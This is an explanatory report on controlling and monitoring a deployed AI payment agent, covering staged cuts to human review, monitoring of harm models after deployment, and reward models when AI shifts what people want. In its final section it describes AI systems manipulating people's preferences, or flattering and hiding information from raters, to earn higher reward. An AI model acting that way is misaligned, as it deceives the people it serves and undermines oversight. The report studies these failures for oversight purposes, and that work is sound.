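| New λ | Measured loss | Margin | Guard | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 | Allowed |
| 0.4 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 13 | Refused |

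The company moves to 0.5 and collects new outcome data, which replace part of its guess about how forgers would react. The step from there to 0.4 is only ten points, so the guard is 3 instead of 6. If forgers have not reacted, the total is 5 + 2 + 3 = 10, which is just allowed. If their reaction has added 1 to the measured loss, the total is 11 and the company stays at 0.5.

The steps don't have to be ten points long. Suppose forgers never react and the measured loss keeps rising by 1 for every ten-point cut in the share of payments reviewed. If the company chose Δα = 7, it stops after any step shorter than (7 − 4)/60, or five points. It moves from 0.5 to 0.4, 0.325, 0.27 and 0.23, then stops because the last step is only about four points. It then reviews 23% of payments and has a harm rate of 6.7, inside the guaranteed range of 3 to 10.

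### How many payments a step needs

For a harm rate p, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With p at 4 per 10,000, a margin of 2 per 10,000 requires

n ≈ 1.96² × 0.0004 / 0.0002² ≈ 38,400,

or roughly 40,000 observed payments. A company that makes 100,000 payments a year needs almost five months to collect them. They would include only about 16 wrongful ones, too few for the formula to be very accurate. An exact interval for 16 in 40,000 runs from 2.3 to 6.5 per 10,000, so the margin on the upper side should be closer to 2.5.

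That is enough for a single check, but the procedure involves many. Li and colleagues therefore divide the permitted chance of failure, δ, by the largest possible number of rounds. With five-point steps there could be 20 rounds, so if δ is 10%, each check may fail only 0.5% of the time. This raises the requirement to about 79,000 payments. They also base the margin on the highest harm rate that could pass the check, here 8 per 10,000, which doubles the requirement to about 158,000. Each step would then take more than a year and a half.

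These figures still rely on the normal approximation. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any sample size, but it doesn't factor in how rare the harm is, so it would require 46 million payments even for one check at 95%. Bernstein's inequality does factor this in and needs about 175,000. An owner with few cases will probably have to accept a weaker guarantee or larger margins.

### The credit experiment

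Li and colleagues tested their procedure on credit records of about 150,000 people, about 10,000 of whom had fallen seriously behind on their debts. They trained a simple model to predict who would fall behind, then used a sample with similar numbers of good and bad borrowers. In the simulation, a lender automatically accepts applicants with low predicted risk and sends the rest to a person. Harm is the share of all applicants who get automatic approval and then fall behind.

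The researchers themselves added the applicants' reaction. Anyone who could get under the cut-off by lowering their predicted risk by 0.3 did so, without becoming more likely to repay. The limit was 30%, Δα was 8.2 percentage points, δ was 10%, and each round used 2,000 applicants. They calculated that the sensitivity was at most 1.38 by multiplying the share of bad borrowers (0.432) by the greatest concentration of those borrowers at any predicted risk (3.20).

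With τ at 1 or 2, almost every run ended within the target range of 21.8% to 30%. As τ was lowered, the share of runs that missed the range rose above the permitted 10% somewhere between τ = 0.5 and τ = 0.2. A guard well below 1.38 was therefore enough in this simulation, but a very small one was not. The researchers never removed the guard entirely. The smallest value they tested was τ = 0.001, and they show those results only in graphs.

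A second test limited the average of the worst 10% of losses, which is closer to what an owner worried about severe harm would want. Averaging over only the worst tenth multiplies the required guard, τ, by ten. The sensitivity was at most 0.205, so τ had to be at least 2.05. This test used 10,000 applicants per round because only 6.4% of borrowers fell behind, and the others gave no information about losses.

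Both tests show that the procedure works when its assumptions hold. The researchers could calculate the sensitivity because they had specified the reaction themselves, whereas a company has to guess how forgers will behave. 2,000 cases were enough because the researchers' 30% limit was 300 times the payment company's.

### A safe start, steady conditions and visible outcomes

Li and colleagues assume that the starting setting causes no loss, though their proof that later settings stay within the limit seems to require only a starting harm rate below it. In the payment example, the loss at λ = 1 is zero by definition because it counts only unreviewed payments. If the company instead counts every wrongful payment, harm may exceed the limit even under full review. Suppose 12 of every 10,000 invoices are wrongful. Reviewers who catch half of them leave 6, but overloaded reviewers who catch a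 tenth leave 10.8, which is already over the limit. Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, which suggests that this worry is realistic.

The guard covers only changes that the step causes. Suppose that after the company approves the move to λ = 0.5, a new gang doubles the measured loss from 4 to 8 for reasons unrelated to the step. If the cut in reviews then adds the expected 3, the rate rises to 11. The company could add a fourth term to the check for outside drift, but in this example that term could be at most 1 per 10,000.

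The company must also learn the outcome of every case that the check counts. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies lenders who see repayment only from the applicants they accept. The paper proves that retraining on those cases alone can give a model as far as possible from the right one, even if deployment affects no one. Its remedy is to set upper and lower limits on the probability of each unseen outcome and train for the worst case within them.

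A payment company has the same problem if reviewers reject invoices without finding out whether they were forged. At λ = 0.5, the measured loss of 4 per 10,000 is 16 wrongful payments in 40,000. Suppose reviewers also rejected 8 doubtful invoices that would no longer get a review. If all 8 were forged, the loss would be 24 payments, or 6 per 10,000. This worst case raises the total from 9 to 11 per 10,000, so the company can't take the step until someone investigates those 8 invoices.

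### Slow, rare and irreversible harm

Late reports make the measured loss too low. If only half of the wrongful payments have been reported when the company considers moving to 0.5, the true loss is 8, not the measured 4, and the total should have been 13. The insurers' correction for development can help.

A slow reaction is harder to correct for, because the extra harm doesn't exist yet when the company checks. Suppose forgers take a year to notice a cut in reviews. The company moves from 0.6 to 0.5 and then, five months later, to 0.4. Both steps pass because the forgers haven't reacted yet, so the measured loss doesn't include their reaction. When they react, they respond to both cuts at once and add 6 per 10,000 to a rate of 5. The guard of 3 covered only the latest step. The company can avoid this by waiting after each step for as long as it expects the reaction to take, which may be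 much longer than it needs to collect 40,000 payments.

Rare harms may not appear in the data. If a harm has probability p in each case, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n cases without harm, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is about 3/n.

Suppose none of the company's 40,000 observed payments involved a thief who had taken over a supplier's email account. The upper limit on the rate of such thefts is 0.75 per 10,000 payments, so there could still be seven a year. To show with the same confidence that they happen less than once every ten years, the company would need 3 million payments without one, or thirty years of records. The limit is even higher for small groups of payments. If only 400 of the payments went to new foreign suppliers and none was wrongful, the rate of wrongful payments in that group could still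 be as high as 75 per 10,000.

Drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make such an effect look more common than it is, because 3/n is an upper limit, not an estimate. The payment company shouldn't budget for seven thefts a year, but it shouldn't treat the risk as zero either. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly and for how long researchers looked for harm. A payment made last week shouldn't count towards n if a theft usually takes two months to discover. Payments made under stricter review are also weak evidence of what will happen under looser review.

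Performative Risk Control never raises λ. If harm exceeds the limit at the current setting, the procedure stops there, so an owner needs a separate rule for tightening. Tightening may not restore the old harm rate, because forgers who learned to get past the agent still know how. For irreversible harm, it is probably better to keep the dangerous cases out of the procedure, for example by always reviewing payments above $100,000.

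A limit on the rate also doesn't cap total harm, which keeps growing as long as the AI is in use. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) describes a way to release new software in stages under a total risk budget. The owner fixes the budget in advance, and an algorithm chooses the share of users who get the software at each stage so that the release is unlikely to exhaust the budget.

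### Choosing the guard when sensitivity is unknown

An owner can start by asking how many cases a step affects and how much each could change. Mahrous and Di Pietro do this for a bank that moves its credit cut-off. The move affects only applicants whose loan decision flips, so the sensitivity is a loan's effect on an applicant's chance of default multiplied by the concentration of applicants near the cut-off.

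Cutting reviews from 60% to 50% of payments means a tenth of all payments lose review. If that raises each one's chance of being wrongful by at most 30 per 10,000, the overall rate rises by at most 3 per 10,000, which is the guard in the example. This calculation fails if forgers who hear about the cut also send more invoices of the kinds that already went unreviewed.

The first steps give some evidence about the reaction, but usually not enough to justify a lower guard. Suppose the company expected a rate of 4 per 10,000 at λ = 0.5 and then observes 5, an apparent reaction of 1. If each rate is based on 40,000 payments, the 95% interval for the reaction runs from −1.9 to 3.9, so the true reaction may be larger than the guard of 3. Trying many settings would show more, but Kehrenberg and colleagues note that recording a distribution map this way could be very expensive or even unethical,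 and the map would cover only the settings tried.

Engineers have the same difficulty when they tune robots or medical devices with safe Bayesian optimisation. The algorithm starts from a safe setting and tries others. It decides which are safe using an assumed bound on how irregular the unknown function is. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, ran a simulated example 10,000 times with a permitted failure rate of 1%. No run tried an unsafe setting when the bound was correct, but 1,338 runs did when it was a quarter of the correct size. A bound that is far too high can leave the algorithm stuck at its starting point.

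Fiedler and colleagues point out that estimating such a bound from trials doesn't solve the problem, because the trials must already be safe. They recommend using a limit on how fast the outcome can change with the setting instead, because practitioners can understand it and relate it to what they know. The guard uses this kind of limit, which may be easier to discuss than the original bound, but *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) describes it as about as hard to estimate.

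Shorter steps reduce the damage from underestimating the sensitivity. By the inequality given earlier, if τ is smaller than ε, harm can exceed the limit by at most (ε − τ) times the step length, apart from sampling error. If the true sensitivity is 50 per 10,000 and the company assumed 30, a ten-point step can push harm over the limit by 2 per 10,000, while a five-point step can push it over by 1. An owner who is unsure of the sensitivity should cap the length of each step as well as choose a high guard.

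*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) uses sensitivity in both ways for AI agents that modify themselves. Its method limits how far an agent may change at once and widens the statistical margin that a change to the agent's tools and instructions must clear. But Sengupta left the second check out of the live coding tests because it took too long, so those results don't show whether it works.

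### What a high guard costs

Doubling τ to 60 per 10,000 makes each step smaller. Starting again from λ = 0.5, with no reaction from forgers and the same Δα, the company needs seven steps instead of four to cut its review rate to about 24%. At 40,000 payments a step, that takes almost three years instead of a little over a year and a half. With less data or a stricter Δα, a high guard can keep the company at full review.

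Whether the delay matters depends on whether the reviews save more than they cost. At $20 a review, reviewing 10 more payments in every 100 costs the company $200,000 a year. Each extra wrongful payment per 10,000 costs it $100,000 a year. The move from 0.6 to 0.5 adds 1 per 10,000 even without a reaction, so it saves money only if the reaction adds less than 1 more. If the reaction is as strong as the guard allows for, the company loses $200,000 a year by making this move, even though the harm limit permits it.

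Other methods don't need a guard. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with an AI policy known to be safe and reweights its past outcomes to estimate the risk of a new one. If the safe policy paid a certain kind of invoice directly 10% of the time and the new one would do so 30% of the time, each recorded outcome of a direct payment counts three times. The method caps these weights and lets the new policy differ from the safe one only as far as the estimated risk permits. This keeps harm under the limit on average. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) aims to keep harm under the limit with high probability in each round, though its guarantee is exact only as the amount of data approaches infinity.

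These methods avoid guessing the sensitivity because an AI's owner can calculate how often each version would take each action. But they assume that the situations the AI meets and the results of its actions don't change in response to the new policy. This assumption is reasonable for an agent's own mistakes, such as paying the same invoice twice. But forgers choose their invoices according to what the agent lets through, so the company still needs a guard for forgery.

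## Reading the warning signs after deployment

An owner who has cut back reviews still has to notice if the harm model stops working. Owners usually track its AUC and calibration, but both can get worse simply because reviews work, as described earlier. A model that causes harm can also appear to get better.

### How a harmful model can gain accuracy

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how a model can harm patients and score better as a result. A hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because of the side effects, it decides to treat only those likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, who have the worse outlook. But fast-growing tumours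 respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients whom radiotherapy was helping.

In an invented example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 of the slow-growing group and 40 of the fast-growing group survive six months. Radiotherapy makes no difference to the first group, but only 20 of the second survive without it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that when a model gives only two scores, its AUC is the average of two shares, the share of survivors who had the higher score and the share of the dead who had the lower one. When everyone gets radiotherapy, both shares are 60%, so the AUC is 0.60. If the fast-growing group no longer gets it, the shares become 60 out of 80 and 80 out of 120, and the AUC rises to 0.71 only because 20 more patients died.

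The paper calls a model self-fulfilling if

AUC after deployment ≥ AUC before deployment,

and harmful if a group of patients has worse outcomes than under the old treatment rule. The radiotherapy model is both.

Whether a model is self-fulfilling depends on how the treatment affects the predicted outcome. The AUC can't fall after deployment if treatment doesn't make that outcome less likely in any group, and it must fall if treatment makes the outcome less likely in every group. A harm model's AUC therefore falls when its warnings trigger effective reviews, but a fall can be a good or bad sign.

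In the payment example from the first section, reviewers stopped half of the wrongful payments in the high-scoring group, and the AUC fell from 0.70 to 0.62. If the company had reviewed no payments before, wrongful payments fell from 100 to 75. If it had reviewed every payment and stopped half of the wrongful ones, wrongful payments rose from 50 to 75. The AUC fell by the same amount in both cases.

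| Who got treatment before | Who gets it now | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | Cases with a high risk of harm | Deployment did harm | Deployment helped |
| Everyone | Cases with a high risk of harm | Deployment helped | Deployment did harm |
| No one | Cases with a good outlook | Deployment helped | Deployment did harm |
| Everyone | Cases with a good outlook | Deployment did harm | Deployment helped |

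The table applies when the old rule treated everyone or no one, one yes-or-no feature divides cases into two groups, the new rule treats only one of those groups, and the mix of cases stays the same. In simulations under these conditions, harmful models gained more than 0.1 in AUC without unusually large treatment effects, and a high AUC before deployment does not protect against this harm.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for checking afterwards whether an existing model did harm. For a new model, they prefer a trial that gives the predictions to randomly chosen care-givers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other care-givers' patients.

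### What it means if calibration never changes

Calibration would have caught the radiotherapy mistake. The model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and only 20% survived once treatment stopped.

The paper also proves that if a model is calibrated on the old data and still calibrated after deployment, then for each group either the treatment did not change or the change made no difference to the outcome. When a decision-making model keeps its calibration, the reason may therefore be that nobody uses it.

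The proof relies on each group having its own score, which is rarely true of a real harm model. Suppose the invented company's model gives the same score, 50 per 10,000, to equal numbers of foreign and domestic payments. Reviews halve the foreign rate to 25, but they also cause delays that lead staff to pay some domestic invoices twice, which raises the domestic rate to 75. The average is still 50, so the model remains calibrated even though the deployment has changed both rates. Outside the paper's simple setting, steady calibration doesn't prove that the model had no effect, so it is a reason to check smaller groups.

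### Adding prevented harm back

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) reports simulations of how much successful prevention distorts accuracy measures. In one test, simulated clinicians treated more of the patients flagged by a published hospital model. The model did not change, but its AUC dropped substantially as treatment became more frequent and more effective. In another test, the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points. The model's measured sensitivity, the share of harmful cases it flags, was then about 40% too low, and its positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that turn out harmful, was about 65% too low. A hospital that relied on these figures might replace or abandon a good model.

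Their correction adds the prevented harm back:

corrected positive predictive value = observed value − (effect of the alerts ÷ share of cases flagged).

The effect of the alerts is the change they cause in the overall harm rate, so it is negative when they prevent harm. At the invented company, 25 of every 10,000 flagged payments are wrongful after review. The model flags a tenth of all payments, and the alerts lower the overall rate by 2.5 per 10,000 payments. Dividing that reduction by the flagged share and adding it back gives a corrected rate of 25 + 2.5/0.1 = 50 per 10,000 flagged payments, which matches the model's prediction.

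If the model affects outcomes only through its alerts, the rate among unflagged cases needs no correction. The owner still needs to know how much harm each review prevents, which requires either a trial or records of everything that influenced both the reviews and the outcomes.

### Tracking only the cases that nobody acted on

An owner who doesn't know how much harm the reviews prevent can check the model using only the cases that got no extra attention. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann et al., 2024) studies this approach for models such as TREWS, which warns hospitals of sepsis. TREWS predicts the risk of septic shock under standard care, so outcomes among patients who got only standard care can test it directly. But doctors give extra treatment to many high-risk patients, so the remaining patients are mostly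 low-risk. If doctors start to trust the model more, its average error among the remaining patients can change even though the model hasn't.

Feng and colleagues therefore compare predictions with outcomes separately at each level of predicted risk. They prove that this works under either of two conditions:

- Exchangeability, described earlier, holds among patients with the same score and the same other recorded details.
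- Doctors' choice of whom to treat does depend on unrecorded signs, but it distorts the observed risk at each score by an amount that stays the same over time.

The second condition is easier to meet. Suppose 50 of every 10,000 payments with a certain score would be wrongful. Reviewers pick out the odd-looking ones, so only 40 of every 10,000 unreviewed payments are wrongful. The company can treat 40 as normal and investigate if the rate reaches 55. The method fails if the reviewers get careless and choose payments at random, because the unreviewed rate then rises to 50 even though neither the model nor the fraud has changed.

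A version of CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, can detect a change. It adds up the gaps between predictions and outcomes from every possible starting date and raises an alarm when the largest total passes a limit. The limit is set so that the chance of any false alarm over the whole monitoring period is, say, 10%. A small but persistent gap can trigger an alarm even if no single month looks unusual.

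In one set of simulations, detecting the change generally took longer when clinicians trusted the model more. The change was largest among the highest-risk patients, and trusting clinicians left few of those patients untreated. An alternative method that gave extra weight to the few untreated high-risk patients never detected the change when trust was high.

Retraining also delayed alarms. It corrected the predictions soon after a small change, so the alarm came much later, but it was too slow to affect the alarm much after a large one. The delay after a small change is harmless if the model really has adapted.

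They also applied the method to a model that predicts nausea after surgery, using 2,434 patient records. Monitoring began in December 2019, and the alarm came in late 2020. The hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, and the pandemic had changed who had surgery and how healthy they were, but the alarm could not show how much each change had contributed.

If the hypothetical company reviews every high-scoring payment, it has no unreviewed payments at those scores to track. A holdout group, described earlier, would supply some.

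### Six designs for a readmission model

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) compares six ways to monitor a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. After seeing the prediction, a doctor either books a follow-up appointment within five days or books nothing. Each way of monitoring tracks one of three things, using one of two sources of data.

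| What the hospital tracks | If doctors decide who gets follow-up | If the hospital randomises follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of the model's yes-or-no predictions | The hospital must first study how doctors decide, and both choices must occur among all kinds of patient | Both choices must occur among all kinds of patient |
| The same accuracy within chosen subgroups | The same, plus an accuracy target for each subgroup | The same, plus an accuracy target for each subgroup |
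| Over-confident risk estimates in any subgroup | The records must contain everything that influenced both the doctors' decisions and the outcome | No extra assumption about how patients got follow-up |

An estimate is over-confident if it is closer to 0% or 100% than the true risk is, by more than a set tolerance. A seventh, naive design tracks average accuracy and ignores the effect of follow-up.

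The researchers simulated twelve settings, each with a sudden change after 500 patients. They varied which patients the change affected, how much their risk changed, and whether it changed outcomes for patients with follow-up or for those without. They capped the chance of a false alarm at 10% over 4,000 patients.

The naive design raised the alarm soonest when the change affected everyone, but only because follow-up had made the model look inaccurate before anything went wrong. In some other settings it was among the slowest. Of the six proper designs, those that tracked over-confidence were consistently the most likely to detect the change, even though the researchers had set the alarm limits in a way that made the other designs more sensitive than usual. The advantage of tracking over-confidence tended to be larger when the change was small or affected fewer patients.

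Randomising follow-up sped up detection when the change affected patients with follow-up, but slowed it when the change affected those without it, because randomising left fewer patients in that group. Feng and colleagues conclude that tracking over-confidence with ordinary hospital data is a reasonable choice here. This approach is also the easiest to set up, although the model may need recalibrating first.

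A company that uses this design for rare harms has to adjust it. The simulation's tolerance of two percentage points is useless when the harm rate is 10 per 10,000, or 0.1%. And because all the predictions are close to 0%, a prediction counts as over-confident only if it is too low, so the design would raise an alarm when there is more harm than predicted but never when there is less.

### Comparing actual with expected harm

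Ansari and colleagues object that the two methods from Feng's teams detect a change but don't measure its size. The owner can measure it by adding up the predicted probabilities for all the cases in a period, which gives the expected number of harms, and comparing that total with the number that occurred.

Suppose the invented company's model expected 80 wrongful payments among 100,000, and 50 occurred. If harms are rare and independent, chance makes the count vary with a standard deviation of about √80, or 8.9. The result is therefore

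(50 − 80)/8.9 = −3.4,

or about 3.4 standard deviations below expectation. Chance alone would produce a count this low less than once in 4,000 such periods.

This calculation treats the 80 as exact. If it is a forecast with a standard error of 15, the combined standard deviation is √(80 + 15²) = 17.5, and the count is only 1.7 standard deviations below the forecast. In that case, the forecast may have been too high.

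The company should also divide the comparison by version, type and severity:

| Invented payments | Expected | Observed | Standard deviations from expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrongful payments | 80 | 50 | −3.4 |
| Older version of the agent | 48 | 30 | −2.6 |
| Newer version | 32 | 20 | −2.1 |
| Forged invoices | 40 | 12 | −4.4 |
| Invoices paid twice | 25 | 24 | −0.2 |
| Payments to the wrong party | 15 | 14 | −0.3 |
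| Losses under $10,000 | 72 | 40 | −3.8 |
| Losses of $10,000 or more | 8 | 10 | +0.7 |

Both versions show the same proportional shortfall, so the update probably didn't cause it. Nearly all of the shortfall is in forged invoices. If the smaller losses average $4,000 and the larger ones $64,000, the company lost the $800,000 it expected to lose, despite making 30 fewer wrongful payments than expected. Two extra large losses offset the savings, but they could easily be chance.

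Checking many groups produces false alarms. With 20 independent groups and the usual 5% test, the company would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Choosing the groups in advance and investigating only gaps of three standard deviations or more would reduce that chance to about 5%.

### Why harm might be lower than expected

The company can't assume that its reviews prevented the 30 expected wrongful payments that didn't occur. Ansari and colleagues note that outcomes may improve because of other changes in practice or the season. An accurate model may also bring no improvement because doctors ignore it or have no effective treatment.

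| Explanation | What the company would find |
|---|---|
| Reviews prevented the harm | Randomly chosen payments without review still go wrong at about 8 per 10,000 |
| Fraud declined for outside reasons | Those payments go wrong at about 5 per 10,000 too, and fraud has not risen elsewhere |
| The harm moved elsewhere | Fraud has risen in payments the agent doesn't handle, such as purchases on company cards |
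| Nobody reported the harm | An audit finds wrongful payments that drew no complaint |

The random sample without review is the most useful check, but it has to be large because the harm is rare. By the formula in *Actions Have Consequences*, the difference between harm rates of 8 and 5 per 10,000 only just reaches significance with about 55,000 payments in each group.

An audit can be smaller if it targets high-scoring payments. If 30 wrongful payments went unreported among 100,000, a random audit of 10,000 would find three on average, with a 5% chance of finding none. If half of the 30 are among the 10,000 high-scoring payments, auditing 2,000 of those would also find three on average. The company should wait for late complaints before starting the audit.

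The expected figure of 80 can also be wrong because of faulty data. If the link to the supplier database breaks and every supplier appears to be new, the model will overstate the risk of ordinary payments. A wrong guess about the cause can badly distort estimates of the model's accuracy. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of estimating a model's current accuracy before any outcomes are known. On an accuracy score from 0 to 1, the method that assumes customers have changed was off by 0.01 when they had, but by 0.16 when a data link had failed. The method that assumes the data are faulty was off by 0.05 when the link had failed, but by 0.41 when customers had changed. Assuming no change in accuracy gave errors of about 0.1 in both cases.

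### Choosing a response

*PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, advises setting the thresholds for action in advance and finding the precise cause before changing a model. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists responses ranging from review and recalibration to withdrawal, and bases the choice on the level of risk. The table applies this advice to a harm model.

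| Response | When to use it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the overall level | Outside drift has changed harm by about the same proportion in every group, and the model still ranks untreated cases well | One correction hides different changes in different groups |
| Refit the model | Errors differ between groups, or the ranking of untreated cases has got worse | The new model mistakes prevented harm for low risk |
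| Restrict use | Harm is above the limit for one type of case, or nobody knows why it has risen | Harm moves to the cases that remain |
| Withdraw the model | Harm is severe or widespread, and the old way of working is safer | The owner removes a model that was preventing harm |

If the checks show that reviews prevented the harm, none of these responses fits. The company should not change the model that selects payments for review, and should use a separate, lower forecast for its budget. Multiplying every prediction by 50/80, or 0.625, could lead it to drop useful reviews, the danger already described for retraining. If faulty data caused the gap, the company should repair the data before considering changes to the model.

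The same correction would be a mistake in the detailed example even if fraud had declined for outside reasons. It would lower the expected number of duplicate payments from 25 to about 16, although 24 occurred. The company would need to refit the model, or at least correct its estimates for forged invoices separately.

If harm is lower than expected, it makes sense to find the cause before acting. If harm is higher, the company should probably restrict use at once and look for the cause afterwards, because collecting a large enough random sample can take months. Before withdrawing the agent, the company should compare the agent's harm with the harm expected if staff did the work. *PRIME 2.0* advises putting any refitted model through every test that the original model passed before deployment.

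### How often to update

The best recent evidence on update frequency comes from *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a study of a hospital near Perth, Western Australia. The researchers trained a model on 133,814 emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 to predict which patients would be admitted, then tested it on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023, one quarter at a time. They left one copy of the model unchanged, retrained a second every quarter, and retrained a third every half-year.

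| Version | Average AUC, 2018–2023 | Average error in predicted daily admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 0.875 | 7.4 beds |
| Retrained half-yearly | 0.893 | 4.0 beds |
| Retrained quarterly | 0.892 | 4.5 beds |

Retraining clearly helped, but quarterly retraining did no better than half-yearly. The two retrained versions differed only in every second quarter, so the researchers used the other quarters as a control. They estimated that the extra retraining changed the error by −0.12 beds, with a 95% interval from −0.71 to 0.46, so a modest benefit is still possible.

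The AUC was again a poor warning sign. The unchanged model had a higher average AUC in the later years than in training (0.875 against 0.860), while its average daily error rose from almost nothing to 7.4 beds, about an eighth of daily admissions. The error also grew over time in the retrained versions. Each retraining used all past data, so recent changes had little effect on them.

This study concerns drift in general. The hospital never used the model's predictions, so the predictions couldn't have changed who was admitted. The study therefore provides no evidence on how often to update a model whose deployment changes the outcomes. Forgers may also react to a payment agent much faster than a hospital's patients change.

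Frequent updates can also hide a lasting change from a monitor that relies on the model's own errors, as *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) found with a forecasting model. The original, unchanged model gave a clearer signal. The paper's monitor also raised false alarms because successive forecast errors were related, and its responses to them could make the predictions worse.

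Suppose the invented company makes 25,000 payments a quarter, and the harm rate rises from 8 per 10,000 to 9, 10, 11 and 12 over the next four quarters. A model that is reset each quarter to the last observed rate predicts 95 wrongful payments over the year. The actual total is 105, only 1.0 standard deviation above that prediction. An unchanged copy of the model predicts 80, so the actual total is 2.8 standard deviations above its prediction. The company can keep such a copy running in the background without letting it influence any decision.

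Updating too often also makes a model of rare harm less reliable. If there are 50 wrongful payments a year, each quarter adds only about 12, and chance alone moves a count that small by more than 25%. The company could compare actual with expected harm every month but refit the model only once a year, or sooner if a check finds a problem that refitting would fix.

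## Value models when the AI changes what people want

An owner can check a harm model against events, such as wrongful payments, but can check a value model only against people's judgements, and using the AI can change those judgements.

A reward model, the most common kind of value model, can fail in two ways. The AI may start producing outputs unlike any that people rated, so the model's scores for them are extrapolations. Or the outputs may stay the same while people come to judge them differently. New ratings fix the first failure, but in the second case they reflect views that the AI may have helped to form, and the owner has to decide whether to accept those views.

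The owner can tell these failures apart by asking people to rate some old outputs again. Suppose 70% of the invented company's staff wanted the payment agent to stop and ask them about unusual invoices at launch. If 70% still do a year later, a drop in the reward model's accuracy probably comes from new kinds of output. If only 30% do, the staff's preferences have changed. People may also change what they ask an AI to do. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) reports that users' requests to language models change considerably over time, which affects models trained on earlier requests, though some of this change may have causes other than the AI.

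### Preferences that change along the way

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend a standard model of decision-making to cover changes in people. In a Markov decision process, an AI acts in steps, and each action changes the situation and earns a reward from a fixed reward function. Their version adds the person's state of mind w, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The rule

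T(sₜ₊₁, wₜ₊₁ | sₜ, wₜ, aₜ)

gives the probability of each new situation s and each new state of mind w after action a. Every state of mind has its own reward function R_w, so a person may welcome an action in one state of mind and object to it in another.

Suppose the payment agent can follow one of two policies, checking unusual invoices with staff ("ask") or sending the money without asking ("pay"). Careful staff score a month of asking at +2 and a month of paying at −3. After one month of "pay" they relax, and relaxed staff score a month of paying at +3 and a month of asking at −1. A month of asking makes them careful again. The table shows the totals over twelve months.

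| Whose preferences count | Ask | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Careful staff, as at the start | +24 | −36 |
| Relaxed staff, as after a month of "pay" | −12 | +36 |
| Staff as they are each month | +24 | +30 |

Careful and relaxed staff rank the policies in opposite orders. An AI trained to maximise the last row would choose "pay", because one bad month is followed by eleven good ones. In Carroll and colleagues' example, an AI can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob scores the first push towards this at −100 and each later one at +100, so influencing him has a positive total score from the third step.

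### Eight notions of alignment

The last row of the table adds up

Σ R_{wₜ}(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁),

in which each step counts as the person judges it at the time. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective with seven others, most of which change whose judgement counts. The choices in the table below assume that staff would have stayed careful without the agent and would score having no agent at 0.

| Notion | Preferences that count | Choice over twelve months | Main weakness |
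|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those people hold at each moment | Pay | Rewards the AI for making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those they hold at the end, applied to the whole period | Pay | Ignores what they wanted before the AI influenced them |
| Initial reward | Those they held at the start | Ask | Locks in early preferences |
| Natural-shifts reward | Those they would have held at each moment without the AI | Ask | Gives no credit for helping people improve on those preferences, and can still allow unwanted influence |
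| Constrained real-time reward | Present ones, provided the AI doesn't alter how they develop | Ask | Often leaves the AI with almost nothing it may do |
| Myopic reward | Present ones, looking only one step ahead | Ask | Allows influence that pleases people at once, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has declared correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose the set |
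| ParetoUD | Every set that people could come to hold | Neither | Often permits only inaction |

ParetoUD stands for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability. A policy is unambiguously desirable if it scores at least as high as having no AI under every set of preferences people could reach. "Ask" fails because relaxed staff score it at −12, and "pay" fails because careful staff score it at −36, so the company would have to drop the agent. If relaxed staff scored a month of asking at +1 instead of −1, "ask" would total 12 with them and 24 with careful staff, and it would pass. ParetoUD is therefore useful only where people's earlier and later preferences don't conflict too much.

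Final reward allows the most influence. It favours "pay" even over a single month, because the staff are relaxed by the end and score that month at +3. Carroll and colleagues compare final reward to the usual way of training language models on human feedback, where raters judge an answer after reading it. An AI can then earn a better rating by flattering the rater or hiding information. They compare real-time reward to recommender systems that maximise clicks over time.

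Initial reward can still lead an AI to change people, although it seems safer. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and then keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes.

Shortening the AI's planning horizon helps only with some kinds of influence. In the payment example, the two policies tie at six months, and "ask" scores higher at any shorter horizon. But an AI needs a longer horizon to have a reason to avoid clickbait, which pleases users immediately and reduces their trust later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

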